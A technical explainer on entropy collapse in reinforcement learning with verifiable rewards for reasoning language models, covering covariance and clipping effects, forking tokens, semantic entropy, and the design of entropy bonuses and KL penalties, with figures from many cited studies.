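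## What is lost when entropy collapses in reinforcement learning?

RLVR usually makes a model's next-token choices much more predictable, often within a few hundred steps. Researchers call a steep fall in average per-token entropy "entropy collapse". They measure this entropy on rollouts sampled during training, without considering what the rollouts mean.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked average entropy in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on maths and coding problems without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

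### Likely tokens with high advantage

The advantage of a rollout measures how much better it did than expected. GRPO computes it by normalising the rollout's reward within its group. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage. The advantage of choosing token a at a given position, A(a), is the average advantage of the rollouts that choose it there.

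A language model gives each token a score z(a), called a logit, and makes the token's probability p(a) proportional to e^z(a). Suppose an update changes the scores by small amounts Δz(a). To a first approximation, each change alters the entropy H by −p(a) × (log p(a) + H) × Δz(a). The average of log p(a) is −H, so these contributions add up to a covariance with a minus sign:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(a), Δz(a)).

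*CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the same derivation. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. In an idealised form of training called natural policy gradient, each score changes by the learning rate η times the token's advantage, which gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p(a), A(a)).

Under the ordinary policy gradient, p(a) × A(a) replaces A(a). Both versions imply that entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantage.

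Suppose a model chooses "so" with probability 0.8 and "but" with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.500 nats. If "so" has an advantage of 0.25 and "but" has −1, the covariance is 0.277. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula and the exact calculation both give a fall in entropy of 0.028 nats. If the signs are reversed, so that the rare token is the successful one, entropy rises by about as much.

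A pretrained model often gives high probability to good outputs, so the covariance tends to be positive. Cui and colleagues found that it stayed positive throughout a run with Qwen2.5 7B and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

A few tokens have a very large effect. At the first training step, the average covariance over all sampled tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.2% averaged 3.112. That top 0.2% contributes about 0.006 to the overall average, which means the remaining tokens average below zero. These figures are only a proxy for the formula, because they compare each token with the rest of the batch instead of with the alternatives at its own position. Because so few tokens have such a large effect, Cui and colleagues designed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain updates on at most 0.2% of tokens. With these methods, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose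 by about 2 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.5 to 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the covariance formula on 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The test used the first formula above, which takes the changes in the scores as given, so the result confirms the link between scores and entropy but is weaker evidence about why the scores changed.

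### Does accuracy have to be paid for with entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy R and average entropy H during training:

R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With H in nats, e^H is the effective number of tokens that the model chooses among at a typical position. The curve therefore says that accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each unit by which that number shrinks. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 40% at zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

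Entropy can't fall below zero, so Cui and colleagues interpreted b − a as a ceiling on performance. They warned that the pattern may not be universal, because other researchers had seen different entropy curves with other models and training data.

Later work supports the warning. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, kept rising and passed that of a run whose entropy collapsed. They also found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. The curve seems to describe training without intervention, and a model can improve without following it.

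The covariance account is also incomplete. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied a reward decided by a coin flip. This reward is unrelated to the model's choices, so the covariance between probability and advantage is zero. The formula therefore predicts constant entropy, but entropy fell in their experiments. The formula leaves out higher-order effects and, more importantly, clipping.

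### How clipping changes entropy

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model soon differs from the one that produced them. To limit the difference, the algorithm divides each sampled token's new probability by its old one. The objective gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token with positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high, or to lower the probability of a token with negative advantage once the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε_high and ε_low are commonly set to 0.2.

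The upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Raising the probability of rare tokens that lead to success would increase entropy, so holding them back lowers it. The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy, because it stops training from pushing unlikely tokens down further.

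Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* for a simplified model in which one token has most of the probability at each position. This assumption is reasonable for real models. In Qwen2.5 3B, one token had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of positions before training and 97% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues gave random rewards to a model with nearly uniform predictions, its entropy stayed roughly constant.

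They also tested the effect directly by copying a model in the middle of training and making the next update with each limit on or off. The upper limit lowered entropy two to three times as much as the lower limit raised it. So when the two limits are set equally, clipping reduces entropy overall, which explains the result with random rewards.

Changing the limits can therefore prevent collapse. Jin and colleagues found that raising ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 made entropy increase during training, while raising ε_low to 0.28 made the collapse worse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* reports matching token-level evidence. Updates blocked by the upper limit tended to be ones that would have raised entropy, and those blocked by the lower limit tended to be ones that would have lowered it. However, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in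 RLVR* (2025) reports worse maths performance both when entropy collapsed and when it grew very large. Very high entropy probably hurts performance because a very random model seldom produces a useful line of reasoning.

Clipping isn't the only cause of collapse. Cui and colleagues used no clipping in the run where they found a persistently positive covariance, and entropy still fell.

### Forking tokens

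Entropy also varies widely between positions, which the average doesn't show. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3 8B's answers to AIME questions. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth had more than 0.672 nats. So the low half adds at most 0.005 nats to the average, while the top fifth adds at least 0.134.

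The low-entropy tokens mostly finish a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. The high-entropy ones include "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens because they often determine where the reasoning goes next. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also reports high entropy at connecting words, and finds that models tend to check and correct their own work where entropy is high.

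RLVR mainly changes the entropy of high-entropy tokens. In a Qwen3 14B model, the positions in the top fifth by entropy before and after training overlapped by 87%. Wang and colleagues trained models using updates from only the top fifth of tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, accuracy was about the same for an 8-billion-parameter model and 8 to 11 percentage points higher on two AIME tests for a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other four fifths gave much worse results.

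High entropy at a forking token doesn't always mean that the possible continuations contain different ideas, though. A model that gives "so" and "thus" similar probabilities can have high entropy at that position, even if the same argument follows either word. When entropy falls at forking tokens, the model could lose variety in its solutions, its phrasing or both.

### Why the ceiling rarely matters

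For long responses, a collapse in token entropy doesn't force semantic entropy to collapse. Semantic entropy can't exceed sequence entropy, but sequence entropy can stay very high even when token entropy is low. Suppose every response has 4,000 tokens and the average token entropy has fallen to 0.05 nats. By the chain rule, the sequence entropy is 4,000 × 0.05 = 200 nats, the same as a uniform choice among about 10⁸⁷ responses.

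An even choice among a thousand different solutions has 6.9 nats of entropy, so the limit would rule it out only if the average fell below 0.0017 nats per token. The limit does matter for short answers. If a three-token answer averages 0.05 nats per token, its semantic entropy can't exceed 0.15 nats.

All 200 nats could come from paraphrase, or a few could come from a choice between several methods. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers have to sample responses and compare their meanings to tell which is true.

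### Counting meanings at branching points

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning in *BODHI*. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions from four strong models and split each solution into steps. They used a language model to judge which steps were equivalent, so that they could merge solutions to the same question into a tree. The tree branches where previously equivalent solutions take different next steps.

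At 200 of these branching points, they gave a model the solution so far and sampled 128 continuations of up to 512 tokens. The judge grouped the continuations by meaning. Saha and colleagues compared two models before and after RLVR, where "before" means after distillation, which is training on solutions written by a stronger model. The changes, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

| Change after RLVR | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
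|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +0.033 (0.01 to 0.06) | +0.070 (0.04 to 0.10) |
| Semantic entropy | −0.17 (−0.27 to −0.07) | −0.43 (−0.55 to −0.32) |
| Number of groups | −2.25 (−3.86 to −0.69) | −7.97 (−9.45 to −6.40) |

This is direct evidence that RLVR can reduce the variety of meanings. Both models were trained with the looser upper clipping limit of 0.28, which evidently didn't prevent the loss. The comparison doesn't show whether the models ended up with less variety than they had before distillation. It also covers only the next steps of a solution, so the effect on complete solutions could be larger or smaller. The judge made five errors in a check of 100 decisions, so it seems fairly reliable.

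In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues tested whether the models had only become more selective about wording. They gave each model two possible continuations, which were either rewordings of the same step or different steps, and measured how evenly it divided its preference between them. In all four models tested, the RLVR version had stronger preferences between different steps than the distilled version, and in three of the four, the gap between versions was larger for different steps than for rewordings. The shifts were small, however. Across a larger set of continuation pairs, the average fall in entropy was between 0.006 and 0.035, where the maximum possible entropy is log 2 (0.69 in nats).

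Less variety of meaning can also be an improvement. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, split evenly between two methods, and the other half are spread evenly over eight mistakes. The semantic entropy is 3 bits. If training removes every mistake and keeps both methods equally common, the entropy falls to 1 bit and nothing useful is lost. Yu and colleagues found some evidence for this benefit. On questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, average token entropy was higher in the wrong responses for all 12 trained models they compared, though two of the differences could be due to chance.

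Mazes make it easier to separate mistakes from useful alternatives, because every move is either legal or not. Saha and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3 8B solve 500 mazes. The distilled version solved 7.6% and the RLVR version 13.0%. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, the distilled version solved 62.6% and the RLVR version only 39.2%. RLVR had taught the model to avoid walls, but it had apparently also made useful legal routes less likely.

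The training also improved other skills. The probability of turning back at a dead end rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. In mathematics, four RLVR models were also better than their distilled counterparts at reaching the right answer after researchers inserted an irrelevant step.

### The first token of a response

Some of the variety may be lost at the first token, which barely affects the average entropy across a response. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied how responses to maths problems begin, usually with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most likely had about 0.00001. The model got 87.7% of the problems right when forced to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when forced to start with the twentieth.

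The choice of first token affected the text that followed. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and compared the meanings of the remaining text. The meanings varied much more when the first token had been chosen uniformly from the top 20 than when it had been sampled in the ordinary way.

During GRPO training, the probability of the most likely opener rose steadily. Kim and No explain that a common opener appears in many successful rollouts and gets credit for each. This explanation is incomplete, because a common opener also appears in many failed rollouts, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. If the opener had no effect on success, credit and blame would cancel on average. The common opener's slightly higher accuracy could account for the rise, and so could the upper clipping limit, which restrains rare openers first.

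If the entropy of the first token fell from 1 nat to zero, the average entropy per token over a 4,000-token response would fall by only 0.00025 nats, which would be hard to see in a training log.

Kim and No also trained models on rollouts that started from a more even mix of openers. Qwen2.5 7B then averaged 43.8% accuracy on four maths tests, compared with 37.6% for ordinary GRPO. Much of that gain came from eight extra correct answers on three small tests, but accuracy also rose for the other models they tried. It may therefore be worth keeping variety during training even when it seems superficial.

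### Good accuracy with almost no entropy

Low entropy doesn't always reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six methods, including GTPO by Simoni and colleagues (2025), which is a different method from Tan and colleagues' GTPO. Simoni's GTPO drove average token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its final accuracy was close to GRPO's.

The differences appeared when the models had many attempts at each problem. Pass@64 is the probability that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by method and calculated an effective number of methods, e to the power of the entropy over those groups. The results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the share of methods retained were:

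| Model | One answer correct | Pass@64 | Effective methods, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before RLVR | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before RLVR | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest methods at both sizes. The difference would matter to someone who samples many answers and can check them, though someone who needs only one answer would hardly notice it.

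The percentage in the last column stays above 0% even after a complete collapse. A model that starts with an effective number of 1.2 solution methods for a problem and ends with one retains 83%. The GTPO figures could therefore mean a mild narrowing or an almost total one. Each training method also had only one run per model, so small differences between training methods mean little.

In the clipping experiments, too, success over many attempts changed more than accuracy on a single attempt. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit while training a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%, but pass@32 rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. Across 15 combinations of clipping settings for a smaller model, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

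### Lowering entropy on purpose

Some researchers have treated low entropy as a goal. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models to minimise entropy, without a checker to score the answers, and reported substantial gains in reasoning.

This can work when a model's most common answer is usually right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, training it to always give its most common answer makes it right every time. If the percentages are reversed, it becomes wrong every time. The training adds no information about which answer is correct, so any benefit depends on which answers the model already gives most often.

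Chen and colleagues conclude that lower entropy isn't enough to improve performance. Random rewards are a useful test because they reduce entropy but carry no information about correctness. Park and colleagues found that entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, whereas earlier researchers had seen clear gains in accuracy mainly with Qwen. Chen and colleagues did find gains in some Llama models, but argue that the fall in entropy didn't cause them.

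Lower entropy can also make a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math 7B generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities per token than its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. Rewarding low entropy during training narrowed the gap further, while rewarding high entropy reduced the narrowing. After a collapse, the model's probabilities would therefore be less useful for spotting mistakes, even if its answers had become more accurate.

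## What does an entropy bonus reward?

The most direct response to entropy collapse is to add entropy to the training objective, so that the optimiser raises it along with the reward. In language-model training, the added term is usually an average of per-token entropies. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, write the objective for a rollout of N tokens as

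reward term + β × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N,

where Hₜ is the per-token entropy at position t, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the bonus. The training software computes each Hₜ exactly, from the full distribution over the vocabulary, but only at prefixes that the model has sampled. (A prefix is the prompt plus the tokens so far.)

The formula doesn't account for the response's meaning, so an even choice between "so" and "thus" adds as much to the bonus as an even choice between two methods of solving the problem.

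### The missing part of the gradient

By the chain rule, summing the token entropies along a rollout, instead of averaging them, gives an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports that this estimate has very low variance with only two to four sampled continuations. But training uses the gradient of the bonus (the direction in which to change the model's parameters) rather than its value, and a good estimate of the entropy can still have the wrong gradient.

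A change in the parameters affects sequence entropy in two ways. It changes the entropy at each prefix, and it changes how often the model reaches each prefix. The usual code treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so it captures only the first effect. Zhang, Vuong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space*, derive both. The gradient of sequence entropy is the expected value of

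Σₜ [∇Hₜ + (Hₜ₊₁ + … + H_N) ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The ∇Hₜ term spreads out the current choice. The other term, which the usual code drops, favours tokens that lead to high entropy later on.

The difference can be large. The earlier model either says "Yes" and stops, or says "No" and then makes ten even two-way choices. If it says "No" with probability q, its sequence entropy is h(q) + 10q bits, where h(q) is the entropy of the first choice. The usual code updates q using only h(q), which is highest at q = 0.5, so it leaves the first choice even. The full gradient raises q until all 1,025 possible responses are equally likely, when the model says "No" 99.9% of the time.

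A trainer could restore the missing part of the gradient by adding the later entropies to each token's reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the general rule that a term in the loss supplies one part of the gradient and the same term in the reward supplies the other. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the KL penalty has the same gap. A version of the bonus that takes less compute puts only the surprise (−log p) of the sampled tokens in the loss. This version adds only noise because its expected gradient is zero. The average of ∇ log p is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1.

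Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the bonus in a game where five hunters chase five rabbits on a small grid. A neural network chose the hunters' moves one after another, much as a language model chooses tokens. The usual bonus shortened the average game by 45% compared with no bonus, and restoring the missing term made no significant difference. The surprise-only version sometimes did worse than no bonus. The game is a weak test of the missing term because every sequence has five moves with the same nine options each, whereas in language a token can end the response or leave thousands of possible continuations.

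### Dividing by length

When the code averages entropy within each response, a token in a 200-token response gets 20 times the weight of a token in a 4,000-token response. Some trainers average over all tokens in a batch, which weights them equally. Either way, the code treats length as a constant, so the bonus doesn't directly encourage the model to drop predictable tokens, although doing so would raise the average.

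Dividing the bonus by N doesn't stop it from growing with length relative to the reward term in GRPO, because GRPO divides the reward term by N too. For responses of equal length, the two divisions cancel, and the update points in the same direction as for the reward plus β times the sum of the entropies. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Jiang and colleagues build on, sums the reward term over tokens. If a trainer does this but still averages the bonus, the effective coefficient on the sum is β/N, so a coefficient of 0.01 becomes 0.0000025 for a 4,000-token response. A value of β that works in one training set-up can therefore be far too weak or too strong in another.

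### Answers with more phrasings get more probability

Suppose training followed the full gradient of reward plus β times sequence entropy, with a finite set of possible outputs and a model that can represent any distribution p over them. Without the bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, if there is only one, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. With the bonus, the objective is

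F(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log p(y),

where r(y) is the reward of output y. To find the maximum, define a distribution p\*(y) = e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(y) = β log p\*(y) + β log Z, and substituting this into F gives

F(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p\*. So p\* is the optimum.

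Now add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that express a meaning m. If they all earn the same reward r(m), then

probability of m ∝ n(m) × e^(r(m)/β),

where n(m) is the number of token sequences that express m. When two answers have equal rewards, only the counts matter. An answer with 1,000 phrasings gets 100 times the probability of an answer with 10, however small β is. To draw level, the answer with 10 phrasings would need a reward that is higher by β log 100, or about 4.6β. (With a KL penalty, the reference policy's probability for the meaning takes the place of the count.)

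The usual code doesn't converge to exactly this distribution, because it leaves out each token's effect on later entropy. At each prefix, it favours an even spread over the next tokens that lead to equal expected reward. Suppose two answers earn the same reward, but one has 1,000 phrasings and the other has 10. If each answer has only one possible opening word, the two end up equally likely. If the first has 20 opening words and the second has 2, the first ends up 10 times as likely. So the implemented bonus still favours answers that the model can phrase in many ways, but the size of the effect depends on where the phrasings diverge.

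In the Paris example, four of the five token sequences mean "Paris" and the fifth is "Lyon". Suppose a checker rewards only "Paris", and training gives each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4. Sequence entropy rises from 1.961 to 2 bits, while semantic entropy falls from 0.469 bits to zero. Losing "Lyon" is harmless because it is wrong, but sequence entropy would have risen by the same amount if the fifth sequence had been a second valid answer.

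### Duplicate actions

Reinforcement learning had this problem before language models. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes an agent with three actions, two of which lead to the same place. An entropy bonus favours choosing each action a third of the time, which sends the agent to that place two thirds of the time. If the agent visited each destination equally often, it would go there half the time.

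Their remedy is to reward the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of the action. When each action has a certain outcome, this means replacing the surprise of an action, −log p(a), with

−log [p(a) + the probability of all other actions with the same outcome].

If three actions are equally likely and two are duplicates, each duplicate has a surprise of 1.585 bits under the ordinary bonus and 0.585 bits after the correction. To find the duplicates, Baram and colleagues train a second model to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it. In one of their tests, the goal is at the top left of a four-room building, and the agent has many copies of the action "Right". With ten copies and one action for each of the other three directions, an agent choosing uniformly would move right, away from the goal, 77% of the time.

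The correction has no effect on the bonus when applied directly to tokens. A language model's state is the text so far, so different tokens always lead to different states and no token exactly duplicates another. Two different responses count as duplicates only under a rule for deciding when they mean the same thing. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, suggests removing redundant tokens or grouping similar ones before computing entropy, but leaves this to future work.

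### Probability on meaningless tokens

Paraphrasing is a fairly harmless way for a model to raise entropy, but a model with a large vocabulary can also do it in a damaging way, by spreading probability over many tokens. Suppose a model is certain of the next token and moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy rises by 0.08 bits. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens, the entropy rises by 0.25 bits, although nearly all of those tokens make no sense in context.

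Whole sequences have the same imbalance. Fu and colleagues argue that maximising sequence entropy tends to spread probability over wrong outputs because they vastly outnumber right ones. In the formula for the optimum, the size of this effect depends on β. If a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right output is e^(1/β) times as probable as each wrong one. That factor is about 10⁸⁷ when β is 0.005 and about 5 × 10⁸ when β is 0.05. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a given ten-token final answer ends one in 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, so right outputs would have most of the probability in the first case and almost none in the second. Even when right outputs have most of the probability, nearly all of them would be random text followed by the right answer if the checker reads only the end.

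Jiang and colleagues saw an explosion of this kind when they trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Entropy stayed under control with a coefficient of 0.001 but exploded by step 40 with 0.005. On a competition problem, the distribution over the first token was then nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and the model wrote mostly meaningless tokens. Entropy was high at nearly every position, instead of only at forking tokens.

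Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction in which one strange token makes the model less certain of the tokens that follow. The reward can also stop counteracting the bonus, because once the later tokens are noise, no earlier token makes success more likely. When every rollout in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus still updates the model.

*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an entropy bonus is riskier for long outputs. If the bonus moves a total probability of ε to invalid tokens at each step, a response of T tokens avoids all of them with probability (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 0.001, that probability is 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192. The formula assumes that one bad token ruins the response, which is too pessimistic for models that can recover from an irrelevant step.

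They tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5 1.5B with different limits on output length. They used PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, and three entropy bonus coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.01. On maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, all three reduced it. The other task was Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The largest coefficient lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a limit of 32 tokens, and from 64.1% to almost zero with a limit of 512.

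Shen reaches a similar conclusion from theory. He proves an upper limit on how far a policy trained with an entropy bonus can fall short of the best one. One part of the limit is

β × (log of the number of possible responses − log of the number of optimal responses).

For 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000, one optimal response and a coefficient of 0.002, this comes to about 73. The reward for a correct answer is only 1, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A guarantee for small problems is therefore of little use for language models, though this doesn't prove that the bonus does harm. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were.

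With small coefficients, an ordinary entropy bonus makes little difference to scores. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with three coefficients and averaged its scores on seven maths benchmarks. GRPO alone scored 51.6, and adding a bonus with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 gave 51.7, 51.1 and 47.2. At 0.01, two other models also scored within 0.2 points of their results without a bonus.

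### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Three groups have tried to fix the bonus by computing entropy over fewer tokens. They keep the most probable tokens at each position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and take the entropy of the result. Suppose a model gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "but" 0.395 and everything else 0.005 in total. If the method keeps only "so" and "but", the restricted entropy depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Moving a little more probability to the other tokens without changing that ratio doesn't increase the bonus.

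Huang and colleagues call their version trust-region entropy. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99. If one token has more than that, the bonus is zero, so it doesn't affect positions where the model is nearly certain. A variant always keeps the top two tokens, even when the second makes no sense. This variant was less stable on Countdown, where the average probability of the top token fell to about 0.67 in the middle of training. With the main version, that probability recovered quickly and settled at about 0.9.

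Jiang and colleagues also keep a small set of probable tokens, which they call the policy nucleus. They apply the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each response, which tend to be forking tokens. Their target is the average entropy at these positions at the start of training, and they penalise the squared distance from it instead of maximising entropy. This removes any incentive for entropy to grow without limit.

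Shen's clamped entropy excludes only the least probable quarter or third of the vocabulary, and the method adjusts the bonus's coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range. For a Qwen model, the exclusion leaves about 100,000 tokens, most of which must still be implausible at any given position, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from excluding the rest. The adjustable coefficient doesn't obviously explain the improvement either. In one comparison, a fixed coefficient gave about the same accuracy, though responses were longer and entropy surged midway through training.

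The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures from Shen and from Jiang and colleagues are averages over six and five maths benchmarks.

| Experiment | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
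| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

The restricted bonus did best in every row, beating the ordinary one by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, since most of the gaps are small and Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score. Jiang and colleagues found a larger gain when they sampled several answers and took the most common one. Accuracy was then 54.6% with their method, 49.2% with an ordinary bonus and 48.7% with none.

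Restricting the vocabulary to plausible tokens stops the entropy bonus from rewarding nonsense, but the bonus still rewards paraphrase. For example, "so" and "thus" are both plausible, so the bonus rewards a model for splitting probability evenly between them.

### Rewarding only correct outputs

Fu and colleagues restrict the bonus to correct responses instead of plausible tokens. Their effective entropy is the usual sum, −Σ p(y) log p(y), taken over correct responses only. The update raises the probability p of a correct response with a weight of −1 − log p, so a correct response with a surprise (−log p) of 200 nats gets a weight of 199, while a wrong one gets zero. They sum surprise over the whole response without dividing by length, so long correct responses tend to get larger weights than short ones. Their method had higher average accuracy than GRPO for models with 1.5 and 7 billion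 parameters. But effective entropy can rise only because the model is right more often, and it still counts each paraphrase of a correct solution as a separate outcome.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) also reward only correct outputs, but they measure how unusual each one is under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their bonus is not an entropy bonus, because the frozen copy doesn't change as the policy does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 23% to 29%, and the version with the bonus reached 36%.

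The bonus also seems to have preserved useful behaviour. Ordinary training reduced the number of passages in which the model proposed a tentative idea by 70%, and those in which it abandoned a line of reasoning by 80%. With the bonus, both stayed closer to their earlier levels. The gain of seven problems was measured on only 100, but the changes in the reasoning make it more likely to be real.

### Does a bonus preserve different solutions?

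Ordinary entropy bonuses have had some success too. They helped with short outputs in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and the adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues used avoided a collapse and improved accuracy on AIME 2024. In Shen's experiments, an ordinary bonus reached GRPO's best score with 9% to 14% less computing time. But accuracy and speed don't show whether the model kept a variety of solutions.

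*DyJR* (2026) compares an entropy bonus with its own method, also called DyJR, which preserves specific successful responses. DyJR stores correct rollouts from the last eight training steps and penalises the model for drifting from the probabilities it gave them when it generated them. On six maths benchmarks, Qwen3 4B averaged 29.8% with GRPO alone, 29.7% with GRPO and an ordinary entropy bonus, 30.3% with a bonus whose coefficient changes, and 34.1% with DyJR. Each bonus had only one training run, and the paper doesn't give the ordinary bonus's coefficient, so a better-tuned bonus might have scored higher.

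Two further tests measured variety directly. In the first, the researchers taught a model five ways of turning a question into a database query in the language SQL. Each way began with its own phrase, such as "Query Plan", so a program could recognise it. They then drew 32 responses to each test question:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | All five approaches on about 80% of questions |
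| After GRPO | Only one approach on 95% of questions |
| After DyJR | At least two approaches on 89% of questions |

The opening phrase is only a label, so this test can't show that the reasoning after it differed or that every approach gave correct answers. In the second test, a language model read 16 full solutions to each of 50 maths problems and grouped them by method, ignoring differences in wording. It found at least two methods on 78% of problems before reinforcement learning, 12% after GRPO and 58% after DyJR. The count includes coherent methods that led to wrong answers, so part of the drop after GRPO may have come from removing wrong solutions.

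Neither test included the model trained with an entropy bonus. Its accuracy barely changed, but it may have kept more methods than GRPO did, or only more ways of wording the same method.

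## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

With a KL penalty of strength β, the training objective is

expected reward − β KL(p‖q),

where p is the policy, q is the reference policy, and both are distributions over complete token sequences. Trainers use the penalty to keep the fluency and general abilities of the original model while the reward changes its behaviour. Because the divergence is over token sequences, it grows with any change in meaning, wording or tokenization.

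### Changes of meaning and changes of style

The divergence splits much as sequence entropy does. Each token sequence y has one meaning m, so p(y) = p(m) × p(y | m), and likewise for q. The log-ratio of the two policies is then a sum:

log [p(y)/q(y)] = log [p(m)/q(m)] + log [p(y | m)/q(y | m)].

Averaging both sides over the policy's outputs gives the chain rule for KL:

KL over token sequences = KL over meanings + expected KL within each meaning.

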